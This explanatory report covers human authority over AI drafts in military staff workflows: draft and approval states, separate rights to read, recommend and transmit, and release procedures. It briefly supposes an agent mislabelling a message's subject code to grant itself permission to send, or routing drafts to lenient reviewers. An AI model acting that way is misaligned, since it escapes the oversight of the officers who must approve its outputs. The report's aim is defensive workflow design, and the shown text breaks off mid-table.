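# Human Authority in AI-Assisted Military Workflows: Drafts, Approval and Separate Permissions to Read, Recommend and Transmit

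## What AI decision-support workflows do and where human authority enters

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse information or propose options for a person who decides. Armed forces use such systems to summarise reports, label drone video, plan supply, rank courses of action and write the staff papers that commanders act on. Each output raises three questions of authority: who answers for it, who may act on it, and who may send it to somebody else. Public debate has focused far more on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that this emphasis has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may have more influence.

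*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software to the 1970s, when programs followed decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. A simple program of this kind calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same inputs always give the same answer. Machine learning replaced many handwritten rules with patterns that software extracts from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how such a system reaches its output. Vendors now also advertise language models for writing briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" assumes the software helps the person who decides, and they point to many cases in which it seems to have reduced that person's role.

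### From a report to an order

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a patrol finds at 06:10 that a flood has damaged a bridge on the road a brigade uses to bring fuel forward. The patrol leader files a situation report, the routine message in which a unit tells its headquarters its position, its condition and what it has seen. The software adds the time and grid reference and puts the report on a shared map. The patrol leader, who saw the bridge, vouches for the facts. The US Marine Corps already files such reports this way. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), the Corps has replaced its manual process with an application inside the Maven Smart System, a data platform widely used across the US armed forces. DefenseScoop, a defence-technology news site, reports that the Corps has made the application, known as ODIN, mandatory.

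In the analysis stage, the software matches the patrol's report with drone images of the same bridge and with the day's convoy schedule. In the real Maven system, AI counts and labels vehicles or people in an image, and analysts review and validate the labels, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A single map also replaces disconnected terminals, whose printouts analysts sometimes had to compare by hand. In the bridge case, a language model then writes two paragraphs telling the headquarters that the bridge is closed and that the afternoon fuel convoy cannot cross.

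Those two paragraphs are a draft, an output for which no authorised person has yet taken responsibility. An engineer officer on the staff checks them against the patrol's report and finds that the model changed "damaged" to "closed". She rings the patrol, learns that light vehicles can still cross, corrects the text and puts her name to it. This step is called acceptance, in which a named person takes responsibility for the content of a draft as staff work. Colleagues can now rely on the summary, but her acceptance does not authorise anyone to move a truck.

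Once the summary is accepted, the software proposes three other routes and ranks them by driving time, fuel burned and exposure to attack. The logistics officer can remove a route, add one that the software missed, or reverse the order before he makes a recommendation to the commander. He has good reason to treat the three measures differently. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which nobody has accurate models or directly observed data. Physics determines how much fuel a heavy truck uses on a hill, but predicting whether the enemy will mine the southern road means guessing what people will do, even when the software gives the answer to one decimal place.

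The commander then chooses the second route, which is slower, because she knows something about the southern road that isn't in any database. Her decision is an approval, meaning that a person with the authority to decide authorises action on an accepted output. If she has delegated that authority for routine supply runs to her chief of staff, his approval counts, but the logistics officer's still does not. The software should do little at this step beyond answering a question about one of the routes or showing the report behind a figure.

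The final step is the order. The software fills in the standard format, and a staff officer checks that the text matches what the commander decided, since a wrong road number here would undo the earlier work. An authorised person then releases the order. Release means letting an output leave the workspace for another unit or system, and it requires a separate judgement because a correct, approved order can still go to the wrong place. If the transport company belongs to an ally, for example, the order may need to omit the paragraph on how the brigade learned about the bridge.

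Human authority begins before acceptance. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* points out that AI systems filter the information around a commander and so shape the options that reach her. Had the software ranked the patrol's report below two hundred others, she would have had no decision to make. A person usually sets these filters. Palantir, the company behind Maven, claims that its MetaConstellation product automatically notifies operators when incoming data meet user-defined rules, as Wood and colleagues note. Whoever writes such a rule decides what the staff will see, often months in advance and without thinking of it as a command decision.

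In the bridge case, a person carried the work from each step to the next. An agent removes some of those handovers. It is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps and uses tools such as databases and messaging. Friar and Payne (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, describe such systems for the US defence department as able to analyse data, make decisions and act with minimal human intervention. An agent with the right connections could read the patrol's report, query the convoy schedule, compare the routes and message the transport company in one run. The engineer officer, the logistics officer and the commander would then step in only if somebody had built those steps into the workflow.

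### Classification, clearance, role and permission

Whether a person or a program may do any of these things depends on classification, clearance, role and permission, which people confuse in everyday speech. A classification, such as Secret, records how much harm disclosing a piece of information could do. A clearance records an authority's judgement, after background checks, that a person may handle information up to a certain classification. A role is a job in the workflow, such as brigade logistics officer, with its duties. A permission is narrower than the other three and allows one account to perform one operation on one kind of thing, such as opening fuel reports or publishing an order.

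An officer with a Secret clearance therefore may not open every Secret file, because the officer's role must also give a reason to see it. Permission to open a file does not by itself allow the officer to propose a new route based on it or forward it to an ally. When the Marine Corps widened access to Maven in October 2026, it kept existing limits on data in place. Its earlier licence covered only certain commands, and only on the US military's network for Secret information. The new one lets personnel at any echelon obtain accounts, but only "within those domains they have authorized access", in the wording that Terrill quotes. That wording covers access to data domains, so separate rules are needed for what a user may recommend or send from inside the application.

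Software has no clearance or rank. It acts through an account, either its own or a user's. An agent running on a logistics officer's account can open anything the officer can open and write to anyone the officer can write to, unless its designers have given it narrower permissions.

### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

The steps of the bridge case follow a much older analysis of machines and their operators. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, as sensors and message systems do; analysing information by combining, summarising or predicting; selecting a decision or action from the alternatives; and carrying out the chosen action. A designer can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all, independently of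 the other three.

The model uses a ten-level scale for decision selection. At level 1 the person does everything without help. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person agrees, which is what most people mean by human approval. At level 6 the person has only a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 the computer acts alone.

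The four stages allow for a system that is more automated at one stage than at another, and for steps up that take unequal amounts of control from the human. A single ladder of this sort, which Sheridan had helped to devise in the 1970s, encourages the opposite assumptions. Two brigades, for example, might both face the damaged bridge, and both commanders might personally approve the new route.

| Stage | First brigade | Second brigade |
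|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Officers read all the morning's reports, which the software sorts by time | The software picks 20 reports out of 900 and hides the rest |
| Analysing it | An officer writes the summary | A language model writes the summary and an officer accepts it |
| Selecting a decision | The software lists every passable route | The software puts forward one route |
| Carrying it out | A clerk types the order and an officer releases it | The software sends the order the moment the commander approves |

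Both brigades could truthfully say their workflow has a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a process that needs a person's action before it can finish. But the phrase doesn't specify at what stage the person acts, what she can see, or what happens if she does nothing. The second commander can only approve or reject a single route, based on a summary of a small selection of the reports, and nobody looks at the order between her approval and its arrival.

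MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports a 12 October speech by Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the commander of US Army Cyber Command. He said his staff decide task by task whether to let an AI agent work alone or have a human check. They watch how the agents perform, retrain them where necessary and gradually give them more freedom. Eubank also said that all the work currently has a human in the loop. The task-by-task list is more informative than that general statement, and it is the one an outsider could check.

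Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers choose a level of automation by considering first its effects on people's mental workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skills, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. On these criteria, a headquarters might reasonably automate the sorting of fuel reports almost completely but keep the choice of route at level 2 or 3. They also caution that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An officer who now checks summaries instead of writing them has a different job and can make different mistakes.

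Language models fit the four-stage model poorly at one point, the boundary between analysis and selection. In a radar or an autopilot, a designer can usually find this boundary, but a language model can cross it within a sentence. For example, "The bridge is closed to heavy vehicles and the convoy should divert south" contains a finding and a recommendation, and a reader who meant to accept only the finding may accept the recommendation too. The four stages remain useful, but somebody has to enforce the boundary because the software's design no longer provides it.

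### How widely armed forces use these systems

Maven is the largest documented example. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by labelling drone video. The US government owns the present platform, and Palantir develops it. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at over 100,000 by 22 September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began between those dates. Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in its first 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August training summit.

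The functions have spread well beyond targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026) and that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). A March 2026 memo directed that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a stable budget line. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) adds that every US combatant command, the headquarters for a region or a worldwide function, already used Maven by then.

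Officials also told Military Times that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. That is about 60 pages a day for each of its 100,000 users, so the software probably processes much of this material before any person reads it, and quite possibly no person ever does. These figures all come from officials with an interest in the programme's success, and the number of users does not show how often Maven's output changed a decision. Some of the sources for DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) questioned Maven's early effect on command and control.

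The US military is now adding agents to the same foundation. On 25 June 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, announced Agent Network, a project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology. The department states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will also recommend courses of action and speed up work that staffs now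 coordinate by hand, while people supervise.

In the four-stage model's terms, the department has made a definite promise about selecting and striking targets. It has promised much less about the two earlier stages, where the agents do most of their work, or about messages that agents pass between systems. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents, some of which staff build for themselves. One anonymous intelligence security official, who is outside the programme but close to the problem, thought that tracking each agent's performance would be a major challenge and governing all of them nearly impossible.

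NATO runs its own version of Maven. Its communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase from Palantir on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts the alliance's missions (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June and had security accreditation for the alliance's classified network. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* refers only to "initial" capability, but NATO's own announcement is the better authority. The platform can run models from different makers, including France's Mistral AI and the US company Meta, so two headquarters may send the same question to different models and get different drafts. Forces News reports that everyone in Allied Command Operations had access by 30 November and that NATO expected to extend it to the whole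 alliance. However, Colonel Arnel David, who directs the roll-out, complains of officers of his own rank who would rather keep using PowerPoint.

Poland's defence ministry also plans to buy Maven to support its command process, on terms that keep the data under the full control of the Polish armed forces, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. A buyer can write control over data into a contract, but it is up to the buyer's own staff to define who in the headquarters has the authority to accept a summary or release an order.

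### Four questions for a specification

Wood and colleagues ask researchers and policymakers to stop debating "AI" in general and to name the system, its task and its limits. CSET gives a practical reason to be this specific, warning that flexible systems without well-defined uses confuse their operators and lead to misuse. A description of a staff workflow has to answer four questions to be precise enough for people to build and inspect the workflow.

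1. What is a draft? The summary of the patrol's report, the ranking of the routes and the text of the order all began as drafts in the bridge case, and each needed a visible mark of that status and a defined event that ended it.
2. Who may accept a draft, and who may approve action on it? The engineer officer could vouch for the state of the bridge. She could not commit the brigade's trucks.
3. Where does the workflow record the approval? An approval record is the stored entry of who approved which exact version, under what authority, when and for what use. If the commander says yes aloud and the software logs only that an order went out, nobody can later establish whether she approved the corrected summary or the earlier one.
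4. Who or what may read, recommend and transmit? A read right is permission to retrieve specified information. A recommendation right is permission to place a proposal on a specified subject before a specified decision-maker, and a transmission right is permission to pass a specified kind of output to a specified system or recipient. An agent that compares routes needs the fuel reports and the convoy schedule, and it may need to put its ranking before the logistics officer. Nothing in that task requires a line to the transport company.

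## Marking AI outputs as drafts

A language model's summary looks finished from the moment it appears. The summary of the damaged bridge read as smoothly before the engineer officer corrected it as it did afterwards, so readers need another way to tell whether anyone has taken responsibility for the text. Typing "DRAFT" at the top of the page is unreliable because anyone can delete the word or lose it by copying only the second paragraph, and an email program will send the page with or without it.

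Draft status is more dependable when the system stores it in a database field for each output, separate from the text, and checks that field before carrying out a command. If the logistics officer tries to send a draft to the transport company, the command fails, even if he has edited the page. The system also reads this field to display the word "DRAFT" on his screen.

### States and transitions

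A staff workflow like the one in the bridge case needs seven states.

| State | Who or what may put an output into it | What people and software may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Software that generates the output, or a person who starts writing it. The system also opens a new draft when anyone edits a later version | Authorised staff may read and edit it inside the workspace. Nobody may act on it or send it out |
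| Under review | The person or agent that prepared it, or the system itself when a source of an accepted output changes | A named reviewer reads it and comments. The system locks the text, and any edit opens a new draft |
| Accepted | A named person with authority over the subject | Staff may rely on it, quote it and put it before the commander. Nobody may act on it yet |
| Approved | A person with the authority to decide, and only from the accepted state | Staff may carry out the action within the terms of the approval |
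| Released | An authorised releaser, from accepted if the output only informs, or from approved if it directs action | The named recipients may use it for its stated purpose. Nobody may change the released version |
| Rejected | The reviewer or the person who decides, with a reason | Staff may read it and copy parts of it into a new draft |
| Withdrawn | The person who accepted, approved or released it, or that person's successor or superior | Staff stop relying on it, and the system notifies everyone who received it or built on it |

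Software can create a draft and submit it for review, but only a person can advance it further. The system may lower an output's status on its own. If a patrol corrects its report, for example, every accepted summary that used the report goes back under review for a person to check again. If an output has been approved or released, the system instead alerts the commander who approved it, and she decides whether to withdraw the approval. Trucks may already be on the road, and halting them halfway could be worse than letting them finish.

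Unlike an order, the engineer officer's summary could go straight from "accepted" to "released" if a neighbouring brigade wanted it, because it doesn't require the brigade to do anything.

A commander may have no time to wait for a reviewer. She can accept a draft summary herself and approve action on it within a few seconds. The system still stores both steps under her name, so anyone who reads the record later can see that nobody else checked the summary.

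### The Military Message System

The US Naval Research Laboratory designed a message system along these lines in the early 1980s. In 2001, Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean traced the project partly to a US military experiment with replacing its message systems with one based on email and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Their security model, published in August 1984, was the first in a journal to start from what an application had to do rather than from the structure of an operating system. Its rules therefore concerned messages and the people who handled them. The 1984 paper also introduced access controls based on users' roles.

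*Specifications for Three Members of the Military Message System (MMS) Family* (Heitmeyer and Cornwell, 1985) described three versions of the system. The smallest could only receive, display and file messages. The largest, M2, also had commands for coordination and release, and it let users control who could do what to each message. Every message was either a draft or sent. These were different data types, and a message's type determined which commands the system would carry out on it. Some commands also required a formal message, a category the user chose when creating the message and which never changed afterwards.

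| Command in M2 | Works on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EDIT and UPDATE | Drafts | Change the text |
| FORCOORD | Formal drafts | Forwards the draft to colleagues for coordination. It remains a draft |
| FORRELEASE | Formal drafts | Forwards the draft to one addressee for release |
| SEND | Drafts | Sends the message to its addressees and turns it into a sent message with a new ID |
| FORACTION | Formal sent messages | Forwards the message to people who are to act on it |
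| DUP | Drafts and sent messages | Makes a copy, which is always a draft |

A user could not forward a draft for action, because FORACTION accepted only sent messages and the system would not complete a command on the wrong type of item. No one could edit a sent message. An officer writing a formal request for fuel would create a draft, and the system would fill in her name or role as the sender. Her colleagues would find the draft in their inboxes, marked "for coord". They could comment in a separate message or, if they had permission to update the draft, change it themselves. She would then forward it to one person for release.

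Each message also had an access set that listed the permitted operations. Each entry specified a user or role, an operation and, if the operation involved two items, the position the message could take, such as source or destination. An officer could therefore have permission to copy from a file but not into it, and a colleague who could display a draft needed a separate entry to update it.

The condition on who may use SEND is in the security model, which every command had to satisfy, rather than in SEND's own specification. As the laboratory worded the rule in 1982, only a user with the role of releaser may release a draft message, and the system must record that user's ID in the message's releaser field. A system security officer assigned the roles each user could hold, so a high clearance alone did not make someone a releaser.

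Heitmeyer and Cornwell defined the commands by their effects and did not specify the screen design. Typing "show message", choosing a menu item and pressing a function key all counted as the same command. This separation would be useful in an AI workflow, where an officer may open the same summary in a chat window, a map or an email program. If each has its own way of sending text, a draft can go out through any program that doesn't check the draft's status. All of them should use a single send command that checks it.

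*Requirements for the Military Message System (MMS) Family* (Heitmeyer, 1986) specified two permanent files for formal messages, one for those received and one for those transmitted. Nobody could remove an entry from either file. Drafts, however, were deleted once nothing referred to them. For AI outputs, it makes sense to keep rejected drafts as well, because the model's change from "damaged" to "closed" is useful evidence of how it makes errors.

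The design had no state between draft and sent. The "for coord" and "for release" marks were attached to inbox entries, not to the message itself, so a draft that five colleagues had agreed on had the same status as one that nobody had opened. That may suit a message, which is written to be sent. But a staff summary might never leave its headquarters, and people there still need to know whether they can rely on it. Separate states for review, acceptance and approval fill this gap.

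The laboratory's design is also better evidence that such rules can be written than that they work in daily use. Payne, Moore and Mihelcic (1994) acknowledge in *An Experience Modeling Critical Requirements* that nobody built a trustworthy implementation, so the practical value of the approach remained unresolved. They had a favourable experience applying the same general method to a device that encrypts the sensitive part of a message and lets the routing information through unencrypted. But that device had no direct human users, so their experience is not evidence of how staff officers would cope with drafts and releasers.

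### Enforcement in current systems

Current systems enforce parts of the same idea. The RFC Editor's *RFC 7912*, a technical specification for email, describes a procedure in which an authorising user must inspect a draft before it can be sent. The U.S. Army's *Submit a draft*, a page of instructions for contributors to its website, says they cannot publish an article immediately and must submit it to a releasing authority, at which point its status changes to "Pending Review". The page isn't about AI, but the limit applies to the contributor's account, so it would also hold back an article written by a language model.

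A written instruction to check AI text before using it is a weaker control than software that holds a summary until a named person accepts it. The instruction depends on every officer remembering it, even at the end of a night shift, and if one forgets, the unchecked text goes out looking the same as checked text. The instruction is still necessary, because software can require a named person to accept a summary but can't make that person read it carefully.

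### Labels of origin

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces intelligence from satellite imagery and maps, labels some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The agency distributes these products without human handling, so readers who know this practice can tell from the label that software made the product and that no analyst checked it before release.

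A label marking an output as AI-generated records its origin, which never changes, while its draft status can change. If an analyst compares a machine's count of parked aircraft with the image and vouches for it, the count is no longer a draft, even though software produced it. People write drafts too, and a captain's hurried note about a bridge is as unsettled as a language model's until someone takes responsibility for it.

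If a headquarters used the single label "machine-generated" to also mean "unchecked", staff would want to remove it when they accepted an output, and later readers would no longer know that a model wrote the text. The captain's note would carry no warning. Two separate fields would avoid both problems, with one permanently recording what produced the output and the other recording its current status.

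In the state table's terms, a machine-generated product of this kind is sent without anyone having accepted it. Whether software should send such products by itself is a question about transmission. The receiving brigade can handle the product's status more simply by entering it in its own workspace as a draft. An intelligence officer there can accept the draft if she has grounds to, and it keeps its label of origin after she accepts it.

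### Copied text

Text most easily loses its draft status when someone copies it out of the draft. This can happen even in a careful design, such as the 1985 specification of the Military Message System. When a user copied part of a message into a separate text file, each piece kept its classification but its type changed to "paragraph". A sentence copied from a Secret draft therefore stayed marked Secret but was no longer marked as a draft. Heitmeyer left ordinary copying between windows outside the scope of the later design, but recognised that it could affect security, for instance when someone copies from a Secret window into an unclassified one.

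Inside the workspace, the system should attach a status to each passage as well as to the whole document, so that a copied passage keeps its status and a link to its source. Text of unknown origin should enter as a draft. The system should also show the status wherever it shows the text, as the laboratory required every command that displayed a message to display the message's classification.

Scanning outgoing mail for the word "DRAFT" would be a poor substitute. Payne and colleagues give the "dirty word" check, a search for forbidden terms, as an example of a rule that may be only a coarse test of whether information is sensitive. Scanning for "DRAFT" would also miss text that has lost its label.

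No software can stop an officer from retyping a draft or reading it out over the radio. The laboratory accepted a similar limit in its security model, since a valid user can always compromise information he has a legitimate right to see. The remaining safeguard is at the receiving end, where the transport company should move its trucks only on an order whose release it can confirm, even if the voice on the radio sounds official.

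### Edits after acceptance

Suppose the logistics officer shortens the accepted summary to fit it on a slide and cuts the clause about light vehicles. The engineer officer's name is now on a text that again lists the bridge as closed. The logistics officer meant no harm and may not have known that the clause mattered.

In the Military Message System, nobody could edit a sent message. Anyone who wanted a different text had to make a copy, which became a new draft with its own ID. An AI workflow should apply this rule earlier, from the moment of acceptance, so that each acceptance or later approval applies to one exact version. The logistics officer's shorter text then becomes a new draft while the accepted version stays unchanged, and the engineer officer can compare the two and accept the new one if she agrees with it.

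The rule also has to cover changes made by software. A spelling corrector can change a place name, and a translation for an ally is a new text. An order that software has put into the standard format is also a draft.

Treating every change this way would become tedious if staff had to repeat a full review to send the same text to one more unit. M2 had a separate command for this case, READDRESS, which copied a formal sent message into a new draft where the user could fill in only the address fields. A modern system could do the same, keeping the acceptance because the content is unchanged but requiring a new release for the new recipient.

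### Displays that change after review

A live map can keep changing after someone has accepted its output. For example, a logistics officer accepts a comparison of three routes at 09:00. At 09:20 an engineer team lowers the load limit of a culvert on the second route, and the software recalculates the ranking. If the screen still shows "accepted" beside the officer's name, it wrongly indicates that he accepted a ranking he has never seen.

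Shared drafts in the Military Message System carried a similar risk. A colleague with update permission could change a draft during coordination after somebody else had read it, and the coordination command, as specified, did not freeze the text.

Acceptance should apply to a saved copy that shows the time of its data. The live display keeps updating and remains a draft, and the system shows the accepted copy beside it, along with any changes since. The commander can then use the accepted 09:00 comparison or wait a few minutes for the logistics officer to look at the new one.

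The headquarters has to decide beforehand which changes put an accepted output back under review, because everyone would soon ignore a system that raised an alarm each time a truck moved fifty metres. A review is clearly needed if a load limit falls below the weight of a loaded fuel truck, but probably not if a driving time changes by two minutes. Whoever sets these thresholds ought to know the subject, because the thresholds determine which changes the staff will have a chance to notice.

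### Summaries built on drafts

A brigade's evening summary might draw on twelve shorter ones from the day. Its readers will tend to assume that somebody has checked all twelve, and the more levels of summary a mistake passes through, the harder it is to find. The problem is worse when one draft feeds several summaries, because three documents may then list a bridge as closed and seem to confirm one another when the claim in all three came from the same unchecked paragraph.

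The rule that prevents this is inheritance. Until a person accepts it, a derived output takes the least settled status among its inputs. With the states in the order draft, under review, accepted, this is a minimum:

status of output = min(status of input 1, status of input 2, …, status of input n)

If ten of the twelve summaries are accepted, one is under review and one is a draft, a document that simply joins them is a draft. If the compiler removes the draft summary, the document is under review. It becomes accepted when the reviewer accepts the summary still under review, or when a person with authority over the subject takes responsibility for the whole document. That person's acceptance does not change the status of the individual summaries, so an unchecked paragraph remains a draft for anyone else who wants to use it. Text reused from a rejected or withdrawn output is treated as a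 draft.

When a language model rewrites the twelve summaries, its wording counts as one more input with draft status, so the result is a draft even when all twelve sources are accepted. This is because rewriting can introduce errors, as when "damaged" became "closed" in the rewrite of a sound report.

The laboratory's security model had a similar rule for secrecy. A message's classification had to be at least as high as that of anything in it, and information taken from an item kept the item's classification. Only a user with the downgrader role could lower a classification, and only by an explicit command. Draft status works the same way in reverse, since combining texts can lower it automatically but only a person can raise it again.

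An AI output should never inherit approval from its inputs. A commander might approve a convoy on the southern road and, separately, repairs to that road on the same afternoon. If an AI merges the two plans into one schedule, both inputs are approved, but nobody has approved sending the convoy through the repair site. The merged schedule can inherit acceptance at most, and the commander has to approve it as a new plan.

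Inheritance works only if the system logs everything the model read, including material it did not cite, because an uncited draft can still affect what it writes. An agent might read three hundred records for a single summary, and no officer could usefully check a list that long before accepting the result. A headquarters can keep the list manageable by restricting the agent to accepted sources when it writes for the commander and letting it search more widely only for the analysts' own use.

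Raw material also needs a starting status, or nothing would leave the draft state. A patrol report can enter as accepted because the patrol leader vouches for it. A drone image is a source with its own time, place and quality, and an analyst can look at it without anyone accepting it first. The label that software puts on the image, such as "two fuel trucks", is an AI output and starts as a draft.

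## Who may accept, approve and release an AI draft

A military staff gathers information, compares options and recommends one, and the commander decides. This process predates software-written documents, and AI drafts can fit into it. The US Army's doctrine publication *Mission Command* (2019) allows a commander to delegate authority to subordinates but leaves her responsible for the result. For example, a chief of staff who approves a routine fuel convoy uses the commander's authority, and she remains responsible for the convoy.

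A delegation works best in writing, with a named holder, a subject, limits and an end time. Software can check approvals against "The chief of staff may approve fuel convoys of up to twelve trucks inside the brigade's area until 18:00 on Friday" because the limits are specific. If the commander only asks the chief of staff to look after the convoys while she is away, nobody can tell whether he may send one down a road that the enemy might have mined. She can revoke a delegation at any time, and the system must then stop accepting his approvals at once.

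US targeting doctrine makes the commander's decision a separate step. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes the six steps of the joint targeting cycle, which begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the results. Staff develop targets in the second step and match them with weapons or other means in the third. The commander decides in the fourth, and forces act in the fifth. A finished target list is therefore still staff work, whether a person or an AI compiled it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013), on which DiNapoli draws, also provides for restricted targets, which forces may attack only within stated limits. A unit that wants to exceed a limit needs approval from the headquarters that set it. Rules of engagement can also require a more senior commander to approve a strike when planners expect more harm to civilians.

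Authority to accept a draft depends more on knowledge of its subject than on rank. The engineer officer, rather than a colonel from the personnel branch, can vouch for the state of a bridge. A headquarters can list the post whose holder may accept drafts on each subject. When a draft covers two subjects, two people accept it, each for one part. When no post is listed for a subject, the draft stays a draft until the chief of staff finds someone competent to check it. Language models make such drafts more common, because a model asked about roads will readily add a paragraph on the weather or the mood of the local population.

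### The drafter, the reviewers and the releasing officer

Formal military messaging has the most developed written procedure for turning one person's draft into an organisation's official message. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share rules for it, published as Allied Communication Publication 121 (ACP 121). Isode's *Draft, Review and Release* summarises the procedure and explains how the company's messaging product, Harrier, carries it out. Because Isode sells Harrier, the paper is good evidence of how an organisation can configure such a system, but not of how well staff use it.

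The paper procedure involved three people. A drafter filled in a form. A releasing officer, senior enough to authorise the message, signed it. An operator in the communications centre checked the authorisation and transmitted the text. Formal messages travel between organisations, such as a ship and a command, and the sender doesn't need to know who in the receiving organisation will handle them. The releasing officer, by signing, accepts formal responsibility on behalf of the whole organisation, and Isode notes that legal responsibility may follow.

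In the bridge case, the transport company sends its trucks south because the brigade has ordered it to. It doesn't need to know whether a captain or a language model wrote the order. If the order contains a wrong road number, the brigade has still given that order and has to correct it through another formal message. The releasing officer can't disown the text by pointing out that software wrote it. He also can't check every fact in every message, so he relies on the engineer officer's acceptance of the summary on which the order is based. The workflow should show him who accepted that summary.

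Moving the form online removes the operator, who retyped the message and checked the signature. Isode reasonably sees no point in paying someone to retype a message, but the signature check is a safeguard. Software has to take it over by refusing to transmit any message that lacks a valid release.

Harrier attaches rights to organisational roles, such as chief engineer, and a person may hold several roles. An administrator can choose one of three settings for a role that cannot release messages.

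| Setting for a role that cannot release | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Can Draft | Prepare messages for a releaser, and nothing more |
| Always Send Directly | Send any message without a releaser |
| Draft or Send Direct | Prepare any message, and send some directly, subject to optional limits on priority and subject |

Only the first suits an agent. An agent with "Always Send Directly" could commit the brigade on any subject. "Draft or Send Direct" lets an administrator restrict direct sending by subject indicator code, a label that routes a message to the right staff. A list of permitted codes is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which would let any subject that nobody thought of go out unchecked. But even a list of permitted codes fails if the agent fills in the code itself, because an agent that mislabels an order as a routine fuel return has in effect granted itself permission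 to send it. A person, or a separate program with fixed rules, has to set any field that determines how much authority a message needs.

Two other features of the product assume a trustworthy human drafter. The drafter picks the releaser from a list and may add or omit approvers, and people in the workflow can change its later steps. People would eventually notice a captain who always chose the most lenient major, but they might not notice an agent that sent every draft to whichever officer replied fastest, because that choice would look efficient. For AI drafts, the headquarters should set the reviewers and the releaser according to each draft's subject and consequences, and should let the drafter add reviewers but not remove any.

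### When a reviewer does not review

Isode lists four replies that a reviewer can send: approve the draft, approve it with a comment, reject it with a comment or a corrected text, or return it as not reviewed. The company treats the last of these as "no objection" but not as a formal approval. A releaser who sees four reviewers' names and no rejections may conclude that four people support the message, when one approved it and three returned it as not reviewed.

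If reviewers don't read a message that a person wrote, at least its author has thought about the text, but when an AI wrote it, possibly no one has. If all three reviewers return an AI draft unread and the system counts their replies as consent, the order can reach the transport company without anyone having read it, and each reviewer can truthfully say that he did not approve it.

A headquarters that treats an unanswered request as approval also changes its level of automation. On the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, it moves from level 5, where the system acts only with human consent, to level 6, where a human has a limited time to veto the action. This may happen through a default setting that the commander has never seen.

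Silence counts as consent in some respectable procedures. NATO adopts many texts by circulating them with a deadline and treating them as agreed if no ally objects in time. That works because national delegations wrote or negotiated the text, know that silence will bind them, and have staff whose job is to read it. A major with sixty AI drafts in his inbox at 03:00 doesn't have the same preparation or support.

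Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* describes dashboards on which each part of a system shows green once it meets its standard, and a full set of green signals often triggers action without further human input. If a staff workflow feeds such a dashboard, "not reviewed" needs its own colour and must block the trigger. The releaser should see a count such as "1 approved, 3 not reviewed", and the system should block release until every required reviewer has approved. Optional reviewers can leave a draft unreviewed without delaying its release.

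Isode's message format has two time fields that help when reviewers are slow, one for when the drafter needs a reply and one for when the draft expires. If the reply deadline passes without an answer, the system should send the draft to a deputy. The draft lapses at its expiry time, and passing either deadline should not turn it into an order.

### An approval matrix

An AI-drafted demolition order needs stricter rules than an AI-drafted timetable. A headquarters can sort outputs by how much an error would matter and by whether anyone could undo it. Outputs often rank high on one measure and low on the other. Rerouting the afternoon convoy affects the whole brigade, but the commander can turn the trucks round. Telling an ally when the convoy leaves usually has little effect, but the headquarters cannot take the information back.

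The matrix below illustrates how these two measures apply to the bridge case. A real headquarters would fill in the posts and times from its own delegations.

| Consequence and example | Who accepts | Who approves | Second person needed | When the authority expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to correct: a summary of the bridge's condition for use inside the headquarters | Engineer officer | Nobody, because it directs no action | No | At the next daily update, or when a source changes |
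| Small and reversible: moving one truck's departure by an hour | Duty logistics officer | The same officer, under a written delegation | No | At the end of the shift, or when the day's changes reach a set total |
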